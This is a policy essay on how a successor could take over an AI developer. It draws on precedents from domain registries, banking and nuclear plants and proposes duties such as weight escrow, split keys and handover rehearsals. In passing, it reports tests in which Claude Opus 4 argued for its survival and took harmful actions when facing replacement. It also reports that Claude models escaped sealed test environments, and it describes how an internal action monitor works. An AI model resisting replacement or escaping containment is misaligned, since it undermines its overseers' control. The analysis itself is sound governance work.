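The British transfer of Hunterston B, where 246 staff moved to the new operator, Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), also kept most of the knowledge in place. While EDF still held the licence, it began setting up an organisation to dismantle the station, and ONR's inspectors examined that work and the site's readiness for an emergency (ONR, 2026). The staff who transferred had therefore already begun the work NRS was hiring them to do.

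The Hunterston handover may be most useful as a rehearsal. Hunterston is the first of seven similar stations that EDF is due to hand over, and Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that Hinkley Point B in Somerset would follow later in 2026. The same companies and regulator can correct at Hinkley whatever went wrong at Hunterston. They will learn less about replacing an operator that resists, since EDF wants to give up all seven stations.

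The US Atomic Energy Act provides for an unwilling operator. If the NRC revokes a licence but the public still needs the plant, the NRC can order a takeover and have the plant operated, with compensation for the owner. But the NRC has no reactor operators of its own and no standby company like Nominet under contract. It would have to find a company willing to run an unfamiliar plant, or persuade the incumbent's staff to stay.

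### What makes a plan usable

| | Domain registries | Large banks | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Excessive downtime, the registry's request or the end of its contract | Insolvency, or the imminent risk of it | Usually a sale or agreed transfer |
| Who decides | ICANN | Bank's board or government in the US; FINMA in Switzerland, though the government arranged the Credit Suisse merger | The regulator, on the successor's application |
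| What the successor receives | Registration data and the domain's entry in the root zone | The whole business, minus the losses that investors bear | Site, records, most of the staff, and a new or transferred licence |
| Who pays | The registry's bond under older contracts, otherwise ICANN | Shareholders and bondholders, with state support for Credit Suisse | The new owner; a dedicated fund for decommissioning |
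| How the authority tests readiness | Yearly inspections of the standby operators and a trial transfer | Reviews of the plans | Assessment of the applicant, with shadow working in Britain |

ICANN's programme is the only one of these in which the authority has made a standby operator practise taking over. The .doosan trial showed that a different organisation could run the domain from what it had received, and an operator that fails its inspection is not assigned emergencies. Credit Suisse received full marks for the quality of its preparations, but those marks could not show whether the authorities would use the plan, or whether clients would stay if they did. Real transfers are even better tests, provided that someone learns from them. ICANN lost the signatures in the .desi transfer but kept them in the .nowruz transfer nine months later.

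Registry handovers are easy to rehearse partly because all registries do the same job. Nominet did not need to learn how .desi worked because it worked much like .uk, which Nominet already ran. A bank, however, has its own subsidiaries and contracts, and a reactor has its own safety case and repair history. Even an experienced successor has to learn these from the incumbent's records and staff.

The data also take up little space. If each name's record is 5 kilobytes, all of .desi takes up less than 10 megabytes, and a domain with 100 million names takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. A registry can regularly send complete copies to an escrow agent, who can check by computer that nothing is missing. Escrow would protect a bank less, because it could preserve a list of the bank's loans but not the depositors' trust that the bank needs to survive.

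An emergency operator can leave a top-level domain almost unchanged for years with little immediate harm. Nominet, for example, has only had to keep .wed's existing names working. But a bank cannot refuse withdrawals for long and still function as a bank, and a reactor needs cooling even after it has shut down. Whoever takes over a bank or a reactor must be able to do the difficult parts of the job on the first day.

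## What would have to change hands at an AI developer

Nobody has yet taken over a leading AI developer the way Nuclear Restoration Services took over Hunterston B. A successor would need the same five things: artefacts, documents, people, facilities with their suppliers, and legal rights. Some would be much harder to obtain than others. It could copy a model in hours but not the data centres that run it, and no contract can force researchers to stay.

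### An inventory for the handover

| Need | What would change hands | What the successor could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Model weights | Run the model at all |
| | Serving code, which spreads the model over many chips and handles users' requests | Run it for many users at a reasonable cost |
| | Training code and data | Retrain the model or build its replacement |
| | Training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises | Go on improving skills such as programming |
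| | Evaluation and monitoring tools | Tell whether a change has made the model dangerous, or block harmful actions |
| Documents | Logs of training runs, failed experiments, known faults and reasons for design choices | Judge which changes are safe |
| People | The researchers and engineers who train the models and deal with failures | Handle problems that nobody has written down |
| Facilities and suppliers | Data centres, chips, electricity and cloud contracts | Serve existing customers |
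| Legal rights | Ownership or licences for the weights, code and data, and customer contracts | Operate lawfully |

Legal compliance would produce few of these documents, since the EU's rules require developers to describe a model but not to explain how to run it. The company's own working records would be more useful. Anthropic, for example, used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate how much of its research its Claude models lead, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

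Some of what a developer knows is explicit enough to be useful to its competitors. From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how fast the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was published. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing this evidence could have given other developers a roadmap. If so, a successor could learn a lot from the same files. But even with 11 weeks of access, METR's researchers changed their minds several times about what might slow progress over the next year.

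Computing capacity is the most expensive item. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It also reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, probably in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion reported in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If customers left during a disputed takeover, the company would still owe these payments, whoever was running it.

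If a new board takes charge of the same company, the company still owns its weights and remains a party to its contracts. A separate organisation would have to acquire the weights and contracts, and suppliers often reserve the right to refuse a new customer. Some might refuse because they sell AI models of their own. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors about its dependence on cloud companies that also compete with it.

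### What a successor could do with the weights

A successor who obtained only the weights would have billions of numbers but no program to run them. Skilled engineers could probably work out much of the model's structure from how the numbers are arranged, but they would have to write the serving code themselves. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and code written for one kind of chip needs a lot of work before it runs well on another.

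An outsider with a model's weights, some code and suitable computers can serve the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the 671 billion weights of its R1 model, along with a paper and basic code for running it. A single server with eight high-end chips can hold the model, and other companies were selling access to it within days. Running a commercial service with millions of users would be harder.

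Outsiders could also correct R1, up to a point. The search company Perplexity wanted a version that would answer questions censored in China. It collected about 40,000 prompts on some 300 sensitive topics, trained the model further, and published the result in February 2025. Later that year, Can Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of Perplexity's model refused such questions again after compression, a common way to make models cheaper to run. A successor trying to save money could undo a safety correction in the same way, and would notice only if it had the right tests.

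Retraining is much harder, because DeepSeek did not publish its training data or its full training code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a public project to recreate both. By May 2025 it had completed the first of three planned steps, reproducing the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Its researchers had DeepSeek's paper to guide them, but the successor to a secretive developer might have no such paper, and would need far more computing power to train a leading model from scratch.

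The weights also do not include the systems that monitor a model at work. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (programs in which Claude carries out tasks by itself) were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made over a billion decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked more than 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of them. A successor could build its own monitor, but it would have to learn for itself which flagged transcripts people should review.

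### What developers preserve now

Storing weights is cheap, and Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has released, and of future models it uses heavily internally, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The company will also write a report on each model it retires, including an interview with the model about its development and use.

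Anthropic made this promise for reasons other than succession: some users are attached to old models, researchers want to study them, and models might have interests of their own. It also wanted to reduce the risk of models resisting replacement. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when facing replacement, particularly by a model with different values, and took harmful actions when the testers left it no other option. A successor that planned to replace the incumbent's models would need to know about this behavior.

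The promise guarantees nothing after the company ends, when a successor might need the weights most. It would not require an insolvency administrator to keep the weights or give them to anyone. It also does not cover the code and tools in the inventory above.

Anthropic has gone further for one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and on request to programmers, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. This continued access helps a successor because somebody has to keep Opus 3 working as chips and software change, for as long as people use it. Engineers who reopen a stored model after ten years may find that nothing runs it any more. NNSA lost a similar advantage when it let its Fogbank pilot plant stop. Anthropic does not promise to keep other models available in this way,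 because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

Other leading developers do not appear to have made a comparable promise. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* recounts that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025 and brought it back after users protested. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026. Customer demand can evidently delay a retirement, but it gives a successor no right to the weights. Publishing the weights is a much stronger guarantee, because copies on thousands of computers will outlast the company. xAI did this with Grok-1 in 2024, and OpenAI with two smaller models in 2025. But anyone can use published weights, including people who would not have been approved under any mandate.

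Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, objects to keeping weights unconditionally. If a model in use turned out to have extremely dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, he thinks its developer might have to destroy it completely, because thieves could steal the stored weights or the model could copy itself elsewhere. This is a serious objection to any plan that distributes copies, because a copy held by an escrow agent to protect the successor would also have to be deleted. One of Haggstrom's readers suggested keeping dangerous models offline in a high-security facility so that researchers could study them. That would reduce the risk of theft but make it harder for a successor to check that the stored copy still worked.

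Businesses that depend on AI can already buy escrow. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* offers to store a customer's model weights, training data, prompts and settings, and to update the deposit every day. The deposit can be released after events that ordinary software contracts rarely cover, such as the withdrawal of a particular model or a steep price rise. At the most thorough of three levels of verification, engineers try to rebuild the AI system from the deposit and run it.

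This is a sales page, and it gives no figures on how many customers have bought the service or recovered a working system. The service also doesn't solve the hardest part, which is keeping access to the underlying model. A customer may own the prompts and extra training that adapt a model to its work, but Codekeeper acknowledges that the developer usually still owns the model itself. A company that has built its product on Claude could deposit everything it made and still have no model to run if Anthropic stopped serving Claude.

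### Three companies and their staff

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last. The company still had its weights, code and contracts, and ChatGPT continued to work. But Microsoft, its main investor and supplier of computing, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

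If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it. Microsoft would have been in a much better position. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it had the rights, people, computers and data to carry on without OpenAI. He was trying to reassure customers about that weekend's events, so he may have overstated this, but Microsoft did have a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.

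The threat was never tested, and some employees might have stayed. Employees also had a financial motive, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The board had also prepared badly, naming two interim chief executives in three days and not explaining its decision well enough to win over the staff. The episode is strong evidence that legal control is not enough to replace the head of an AI company, but weaker evidence that no board could do it.

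Anthropic's employees may have a more formal way to resist. Mowshowitz writes that they and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the seven founders will also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Basu reports in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* that the prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The people a successor would most want to keep would therefore be well placed to block it.

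In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, a Californian start-up with a chatbot called Pi, along with two of its three founders. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Less than two weeks earlier, Inflection had released a model that it claimed was almost as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.

Inflection kept its model weights and its name, and hired a new chief executive, Sean White. It kept Pi running, with limits on use, and began selling adapted models to businesses. So the remaining organisation could run and modify its models. But in November 2024 White told TechCrunch that Inflection would no longer compete to build the most advanced models. Losing the team was probably one reason. Another was the cost of each new generation of models, which was rising so fast that the original team might also have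 given up.

In September 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, with its know-how, amounted to a merger when combined with the licence, although it allowed the deal. On that view, most of what made Inflection an AI developer had moved to Microsoft, even though Inflection still legally owned the weights.

Windsurf, which made a programming tool, broke up over a weekend. On Friday 11 July 2025, after a planned sale to OpenAI had fallen through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, another founder and some of its researchers. Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence to Windsurf's technology. More than 200 employees remained, and Windsurf kept its product and customers but lost its research leaders. By Monday, Cognition, another maker of programming tools, had agreed to buy the company.

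The product kept working, and in October Cognition released a new model for it. But Cognition had its own engineers, so this does not show that Windsurf's remaining staff could have built the model alone. Within a month of the purchase, Cognition had dismissed 30 of them and offered the others money to leave. A successor that already does similar work apparently needs fewer of the incumbent's people, as Nominet did when it took over .desi.

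Windsurf also shows how a change of owner can lead suppliers to cut a company off. Its customers wanted to use Claude in the tool, but in June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice. Anthropic restored access after Cognition bought the company. A successor to an AI developer could have the same trouble with a chipmaker or cloud provider that disliked the new management.

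### When the model writes the code

At Anthropic, Claude now does much of the work that used to give engineers their know-how. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and internal systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September the figure was over 90%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which cites Anthropic's prospectus.

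These are the company's own figures. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or show how much of the code people corrected before using it. An earlier claim also gives reason for caution. In autumn 2025, after the press reported that AI was already writing 90% of Anthropic's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it was not. Anthropic's published figure of 80% for the following May suggests that Redwood Research was right.

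Research has changed less than programming. Anthropic's index rates tasks on a six-level scale. By August 2026, Claude had reached the fifth level for 26% of research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that no area had reached the top level, where nobody needs to be involved. METR, which did not have to rely on the company's index, concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training without people.

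Claude could make a handover easier. A successor would have many faults to trace, and if Claude can explain and repair Anthropic's code, a successor with a working copy of Claude would depend less on the engineers who left. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, fixing errors and learning about the codebase were among their most common uses of Claude. *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background, and it traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that this would normally have taken two or three days.

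Anthropic's growth also suggests that newcomers can learn its systems quickly. It had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff at the later date had been there for less than two years. Nuclear plants allow two years to train one replacement for an expert. But most of Anthropic's newcomers could ask longer-serving colleagues for help, which a successor to a hostile incumbent could not do.

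AI agents leave better records than people do. An engineer may fix a fault without telling anyone how, whereas a log can show what an agent tried and in what order. At a billion decisions a month, people could read only a tiny part of these logs, but a successor could use another model to search them.

The same changes could leave fewer people who understand the system. The average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Engineers cannot have read all of it as closely as they once read their own. Claude also reviews proposed changes, and Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the errors that caused past failures of its website. One employee said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another missed the small favours colleagues asked of each other before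 they started asking Claude. Colleagues also passed on tacit knowledge through those favours.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people learn less when an AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one, and they were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to check a machine's work. However, participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment covered a short task and a new tool, so it cannot show how well experienced engineers understand a system they have supervised for years.

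A successor that relied on the model in place of the staff would also have to get it running before it could help, and the first faults might be in the serving code. It would then need a great deal of computing power. Since April 2026, Anthropic's own monthly use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. A successor with the weights but only a few servers would have the same know-how but could use much less of it.

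A more serious problem is that the successor might not be able to trust the answers. Anthropic warns investors that models that help build later models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A model that inherited a flaw may be unable to recognise it in the code it is explaining. If the incumbent had been removed for hiding something, the successor would be asking a model that the incumbent had trained. The successor could compare the answers with those of another developer's model, but would still need people who knew the system well enough to decide which model was right.

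## Duties that could be conditions of an AI trustee's mandate

Whoever appoints an AI trustee could make staying replaceable a condition of its mandate. Seven duties would help. The trustee would file records with an outsider, report each year on whose knowledge it depends, and preserve its weights and code. It would accept a second team able to run the system and take part in handover rehearsals. It would also employ staff on terms that survive a change of trustee, and pay into a reserve fund.

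Only two of these duties build on published ideas about AI. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, and policy analysts have suggested confidential filings with a regulator. The other five are inferences from nuclear power, banking and domain names. All seven draft clauses below are inferences too, and the periods and amounts in them are illustrative.

The duties would bind the trustee as an organisation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI law should generally apply to large developers instead of particular models, because models change too quickly to define. It suggests, for example, covering any company that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. It sketches possible duties, from disclosure to nuclear-style oversight, without endorsing any. This approach suits succession because staff,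 suppliers and working habits do not belong to any one model. A trustee might try to escape its duties by moving its model weights to a subsidiary, so the mandate should also cover companies under the same control, as banking rules do.

The appointing body could not credibly threaten to remove a trustee that had neglected these duties. It therefore needs lesser penalties, such as the ban on expansion that American regulators imposed on Wells Fargo when its living will was inadequate. The appointing body could bar a trustee from releasing new models or adding computing capacity until the trustee had corrected its failures.

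### Records held outside the trustee

> Within 30 days of each major change, the trustee must give a custodian the records that a competent outsider would need to run and modify the system. The appointing body chooses the custodian.

The file would contain the trustee's working records, so a successor would have the documents it needed even if the incumbent refused to help.

A trustee could technically comply by filing thousands of useless pages. To guard against this, a checker could pick a fault that the trustee had recently fixed and ask an outside engineer to diagnose it from the file alone. A company officer would certify each filing, as in American nuclear regulation. If a certificate were false, the officer would lose their job and new releases would stop until the trustee had corrected the file.

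*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a similar proposal in a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation. Under that plan, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact. Khan recommends giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted version of the report and having someone rule on disputed redactions. This is meant to keep developers honest in their safety reports, but the same regulator could also hold the records for a successor.

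The main drawback is likely to be a loss of candour. A court could order the custodian to hand over the file, and engineers who know this may stop writing down their doubts. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. Trustees' records would need similar protection, which only legislators can give.

### A yearly knowledge loss assessment

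Each year, the trustee must rate how hard it would be to replace the holder of each post. It must then send the appointing body these ratings, its retention plans and a list of systems that no employee can explain.

The appointing body learns from this duty which people a successor would need most. The duty leaves out retirement dates, which are of little use at AI companies. It adds a list of unexplained systems to the IAEA's method, to cover code that a model wrote and nobody fully understands.

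A trustee has reasons to distort the ratings in either direction, because low ratings make it look well prepared and high ones make its removal look dangerous. The checker should therefore choose which staff to interview and ask some of the named replacements to do the work unaided. If the trustee has hidden a serious gap, the appointing body could send in its own assessors at the trustee's expense.

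The assessment takes some of managers' time, but the risk of a leak is a bigger drawback. A list of the people a company cannot replace would be very useful to spies and competitors' recruiters. The appointing body should name only the people with the top rating and keep the list as secure as the model's code.

### Preserved weights and code

At least once a month, the trustee must store an encrypted copy of the weights of every model in use, along with the code and monitoring tools needed to run it, in a place the trustee does not control. The trustee may not destroy its own copy without the appointing body's consent.

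A successor would have nothing to run without this material. A monthly date also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider that question a serious difficulty because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models.

Software customers have often found that deposits were out of date. An automatic monthly deposit would limit the problem, because programmers could recreate a month's changes far more easily than a year's. The checker would rebuild the system from the deposit and compare its answers with those of the model in use. If a deposit was late or did not work, the trustee could not release anything new until it had made a working one. Storing a few terabytes costs perhaps a few hundred dollars a year, so the main cost is security.

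A trustee could preserve weights in three ways:

| | Deposit with one agent | Encrypted deposit with a split key | Proof of retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders hold | A full copy | An encrypted copy, and pieces of the key | A fingerprint of the file |
| What a thief needs from them | Access to the agent | The encrypted copy and several pieces of the key | Nothing they hold would help |
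| If the incumbent refuses to cooperate | The agent can release the copy | Enough key holders can release it | A successor gets nothing |
| What still needs checking | Whether the copy is complete and works | Whether the copy is complete and works | Whether the file is the real model |

Proof of retention is a cryptographic check that someone still holds a file. When the trustee archives a model, it divides the file into blocks and registers a short fingerprint calculated from all of them. Later, a checker picks some blocks at random, and the trustee must send an answer that it can calculate only if it still has those blocks. The checker tests the answer against the fingerprint. Cryptographers can design the answer so that it reveals nothing about the model's weights.

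If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, a check of n random blocks will fail to detect the loss with probability (1 − f)^n. If 1% are missing, a check of 460 blocks will detect the loss about 99% of the time. Smaller losses are harder to detect, so the trustee can also store some redundant data for rebuilding a few lost blocks.

Some writers on AI have suggested that developers publish such proofs for the models they retire. Outsiders could then check that Anthropic is keeping its promise to preserve its weights, without creating another copy that could be stolen. But a company could register and store a file of zeros, so an auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file was the real model. Even then, the proof would not help a successor if the incumbent refused to hand over the weights.

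### Splitting the key

With a split key, the trustee encrypts the weights and divides the key among, say, five holders. Any three of them can rebuild it, but two cannot learn anything about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It hides the key, k, in the formula for a curve:

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

The trustee chooses a and b at random, then gives f(1) to the first holder, f(2) to the second, and so on. Three points determine the curve, and so the key. Suppose k is 7, a is 2 and b is 3. The first three holders receive 12, 23 and 40, and can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that keeps only remainders, so two holders together know no more about the key than a stranger does.

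Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that thieves obtain at least three pieces is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Suppose each holder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a successor needs the key. Release fails if at least three are unavailable:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

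Three of five is a reasonable compromise between the two risks:

| Holders needed | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that release fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 5% | 10% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |

The risk of theft grows if the holders keep the same pieces for years, because a thief can collect them one at a time. Over ten years, each holder would have a 40% chance of being compromised at least once, and thieves would have about a 32% chance of getting three pieces. Replacing the pieces every year and destroying the old ones would keep the ten-year risk near 1.2%.

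These figures depend on the holders failing independently, and they may not. If all five store their pieces with the same software, one flaw could expose every piece at once. Adding a 1% chance of such a flaw raises the annual risk from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A government could also order three holders in its territory to surrender or withhold their pieces, and a rich incumbent could threaten all five with lawsuits. The appointing body should therefore avoid having more than two holders that share a country, storage software or source of money. It cannot remove every common cause of failure, since the crisis that makes a successor necessary may also disrupt the holders.

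### Theft and the power to release

Encryption weakens the objection that thieves can steal any copy, but doesn't remove it. The copy that the trustee is running would usually be easier to attack than an encrypted deposit. But somebody has to decrypt the deposit to test it, and that creates another opportunity for theft. For the most dangerous models, the added risk may outweigh the benefit to a successor.

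The appointing body might also decide that a model is too dangerous to keep, as Haggstrom argues could happen. It could order the trustee and the agents to destroy their copies, but it could never be sure that they had, because no test can prove that a file is gone the way proof of retention can prove that someone has it. This is a good reason to make few copies.

Someone must also decide when a release condition has occurred, and that gives them power over the trustee. An appointing body that could release the weights on its own word might use a minor breach to hand the system to an ally. If the key holders decided by themselves, any three could do the same. The mandate could instead require the appointing body to declare the event and a separate tribunal to confirm it within days. The holders could then release the key only to a successor approved in advance, who could not be a member of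 either body. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow down a legitimate release and would not work if the same faction controlled both bodies, so this objection also stands.

### A second team

> A team that the trustee neither employs nor pays must be able to run the system for 90 days without the trustee's help.

This duty would provide the people needed, at least until a permanent successor can hire its own. The trustee would have to train the team and show it how the system behaves, and the appointing body would test the team through rehearsals. A trustee that obstructed the team would face the same freeze on new releases. If the team was not good enough, the appointing body would have to replace it, because a trustee should not lose its mandate for someone else's incompetence.

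The nearest precedent is Nominet, which can take over a failed domain because it runs similar ones every day. A rival AI developer would also have daily practice, but it would learn its competitor's secrets. Its takeover would also leave fewer independent developers, just as the rescue of Credit Suisse left Switzerland with one global bank. A public body would avoid both problems, but its staff would have little daily practice.

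Salaries and computing would cost a lot. Employing 40 engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $40 million a year, before any spending on computing.

Having a second team also gives more people dangerous skills. This matters less for running a model, since engineers at many companies already know how. Skills in training a more powerful model or removing a model's safeguards are more dangerous to spread, so the team should not learn either unless it has to. Limiting what the team learns reduces the danger but does not eliminate it, because an engineer who can run the model's safeguards will have some idea of how to switch them off. The appointing body could also forbid team members to work for another developer at the same time. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies and outside evaluators have discussed a similar restriction.

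### Handover rehearsals

> At least once a year, on a date the appointing body chooses, the second team must rebuild the system from the deposited material and run it without speaking to the trustee's staff.

A rehearsal tests whether the records, weights and team work together. The key holders would release a key for that month's deposit, and the team would install the model on separate computers and send it a sample of past requests. The team would also have to find a fault the checker had planted. The team would write down every question it wanted to ask the trustee, and the trustee would have to add the answers to its records. The trustee would have 60 days to fix any serious gaps before the rehearsal was repeated. If it failed again through its own fault, new releases would stop.

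Rehearsals are the best safeguard against a trustee that complies only on paper, because they test whether the system actually runs, however impressive the trustee's documents are. The appointing body should give little notice of a rehearsal, so that the trustee cannot prepare a special deposit for it. But a rehearsal cannot show whether customers and suppliers would stay during a real dispute.

The main drawback is the risk of an accident, because the team would have less experience running a powerful system than its usual operators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Those environments belonged to experienced developers and their partners, and a second team might do worse. The team should start with an older model that has no access to the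 internet or other tools. This would be a weaker test, but the appointing body could make it harder as the team improved.

### Staff terms that survive a change of trustee

Every employment contract must continue if the trustee changes, protect the pay and shares staff have already earned, and provide a bonus to those who work for the successor for six months.

Staff may follow a departing leader partly because they fear losing money, as many at OpenAI did in 2023. This duty weakens that motive. A checker could read a sample of contracts and confirm that someone outside the trustee holds the money for the bonuses. If the trustee used contracts that punished people for helping a successor, it would have to cancel those terms and compensate anyone who had lost out.

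Shares are the difficult part. Staff can keep theirs if the same company continues under new directors, but a separate successor would need to offer something of similar value. If 200 essential employees each received a $1 million bonus, the $200 million total would be the main cost. At a leading developer, the bonus might still be less than some of them could earn by joining a competitor.

No clause can make staff stay. Courts generally do not force people to keep working for an employer, and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most agreements not to join a competitor. Some researchers may also leave because they trust the old leaders more than the new ones. The appointing body can only make staying attractive and reduce the number of people it cannot do without.

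### A reserve fund

> The trustee must keep with an independent holder enough money to run the system at a reduced level for 90 days.

The fund would pay for computers and staff while the successor arranged its own funding. Compliance is easy to check, because the holder can report the balance every month. If the balance fell too low, the trustee could not pay dividends or expand until it had topped up the fund.

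For a leading developer, a reserve that covers even a short period is expensive. Three months of Anthropic's expected payments to SpaceXAI, only one of its suppliers, would come to about $9.3 billion. If tying up that money cost 5% a year, Anthropic would pay $465 million annually. A reserve for a tenth of the capacity would cost $46.5 million a year, but only if the supplier accepted a tenth of the payment. The contracts should therefore let a successor take over part of the capacity on the same terms.

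A large reserve would also keep small organisations and charities from becoming trustees. Khan warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups that want to build leading models, and a multi-billion-dollar deposit would be a much larger barrier. If the appointing body set the reserve too high, only the incumbent might be able to afford it.

### Could embedded evaluators do the checking?

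In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators are the closest thing the leading AI companies have to inspectors. Anthropic expects them to verify that it keeps its safety commitments (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Those commitments could include duties to a successor.

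Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes furthest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to much the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

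METR could help with several of the seven duties. Its staff could compare the records with what they see at work, and look for important people whom the yearly assessment had missed. But Anthropic does not let them see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture (how its parts fit together). Without the architecture, METR would find it hard to judge whether a deposit contained everything needed to run the model. If Anthropic or a second team rebuilt the model, METR could still check whether the copy gave the same answers as the original.

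OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some source code, training data, technical documentation and intermediate versions of models, depending on the evaluation. That access could be enough to check a deposit, but their current tasks cover the behaviour of models and the company's safeguards, not succession.

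The assessors' assignments are also too short for monthly deposits and yearly rehearsals, which need someone in place long term. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests.

A more serious problem for succession is that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI could therefore keep the assessors away from an engineer whose departure would stop the system. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally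 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

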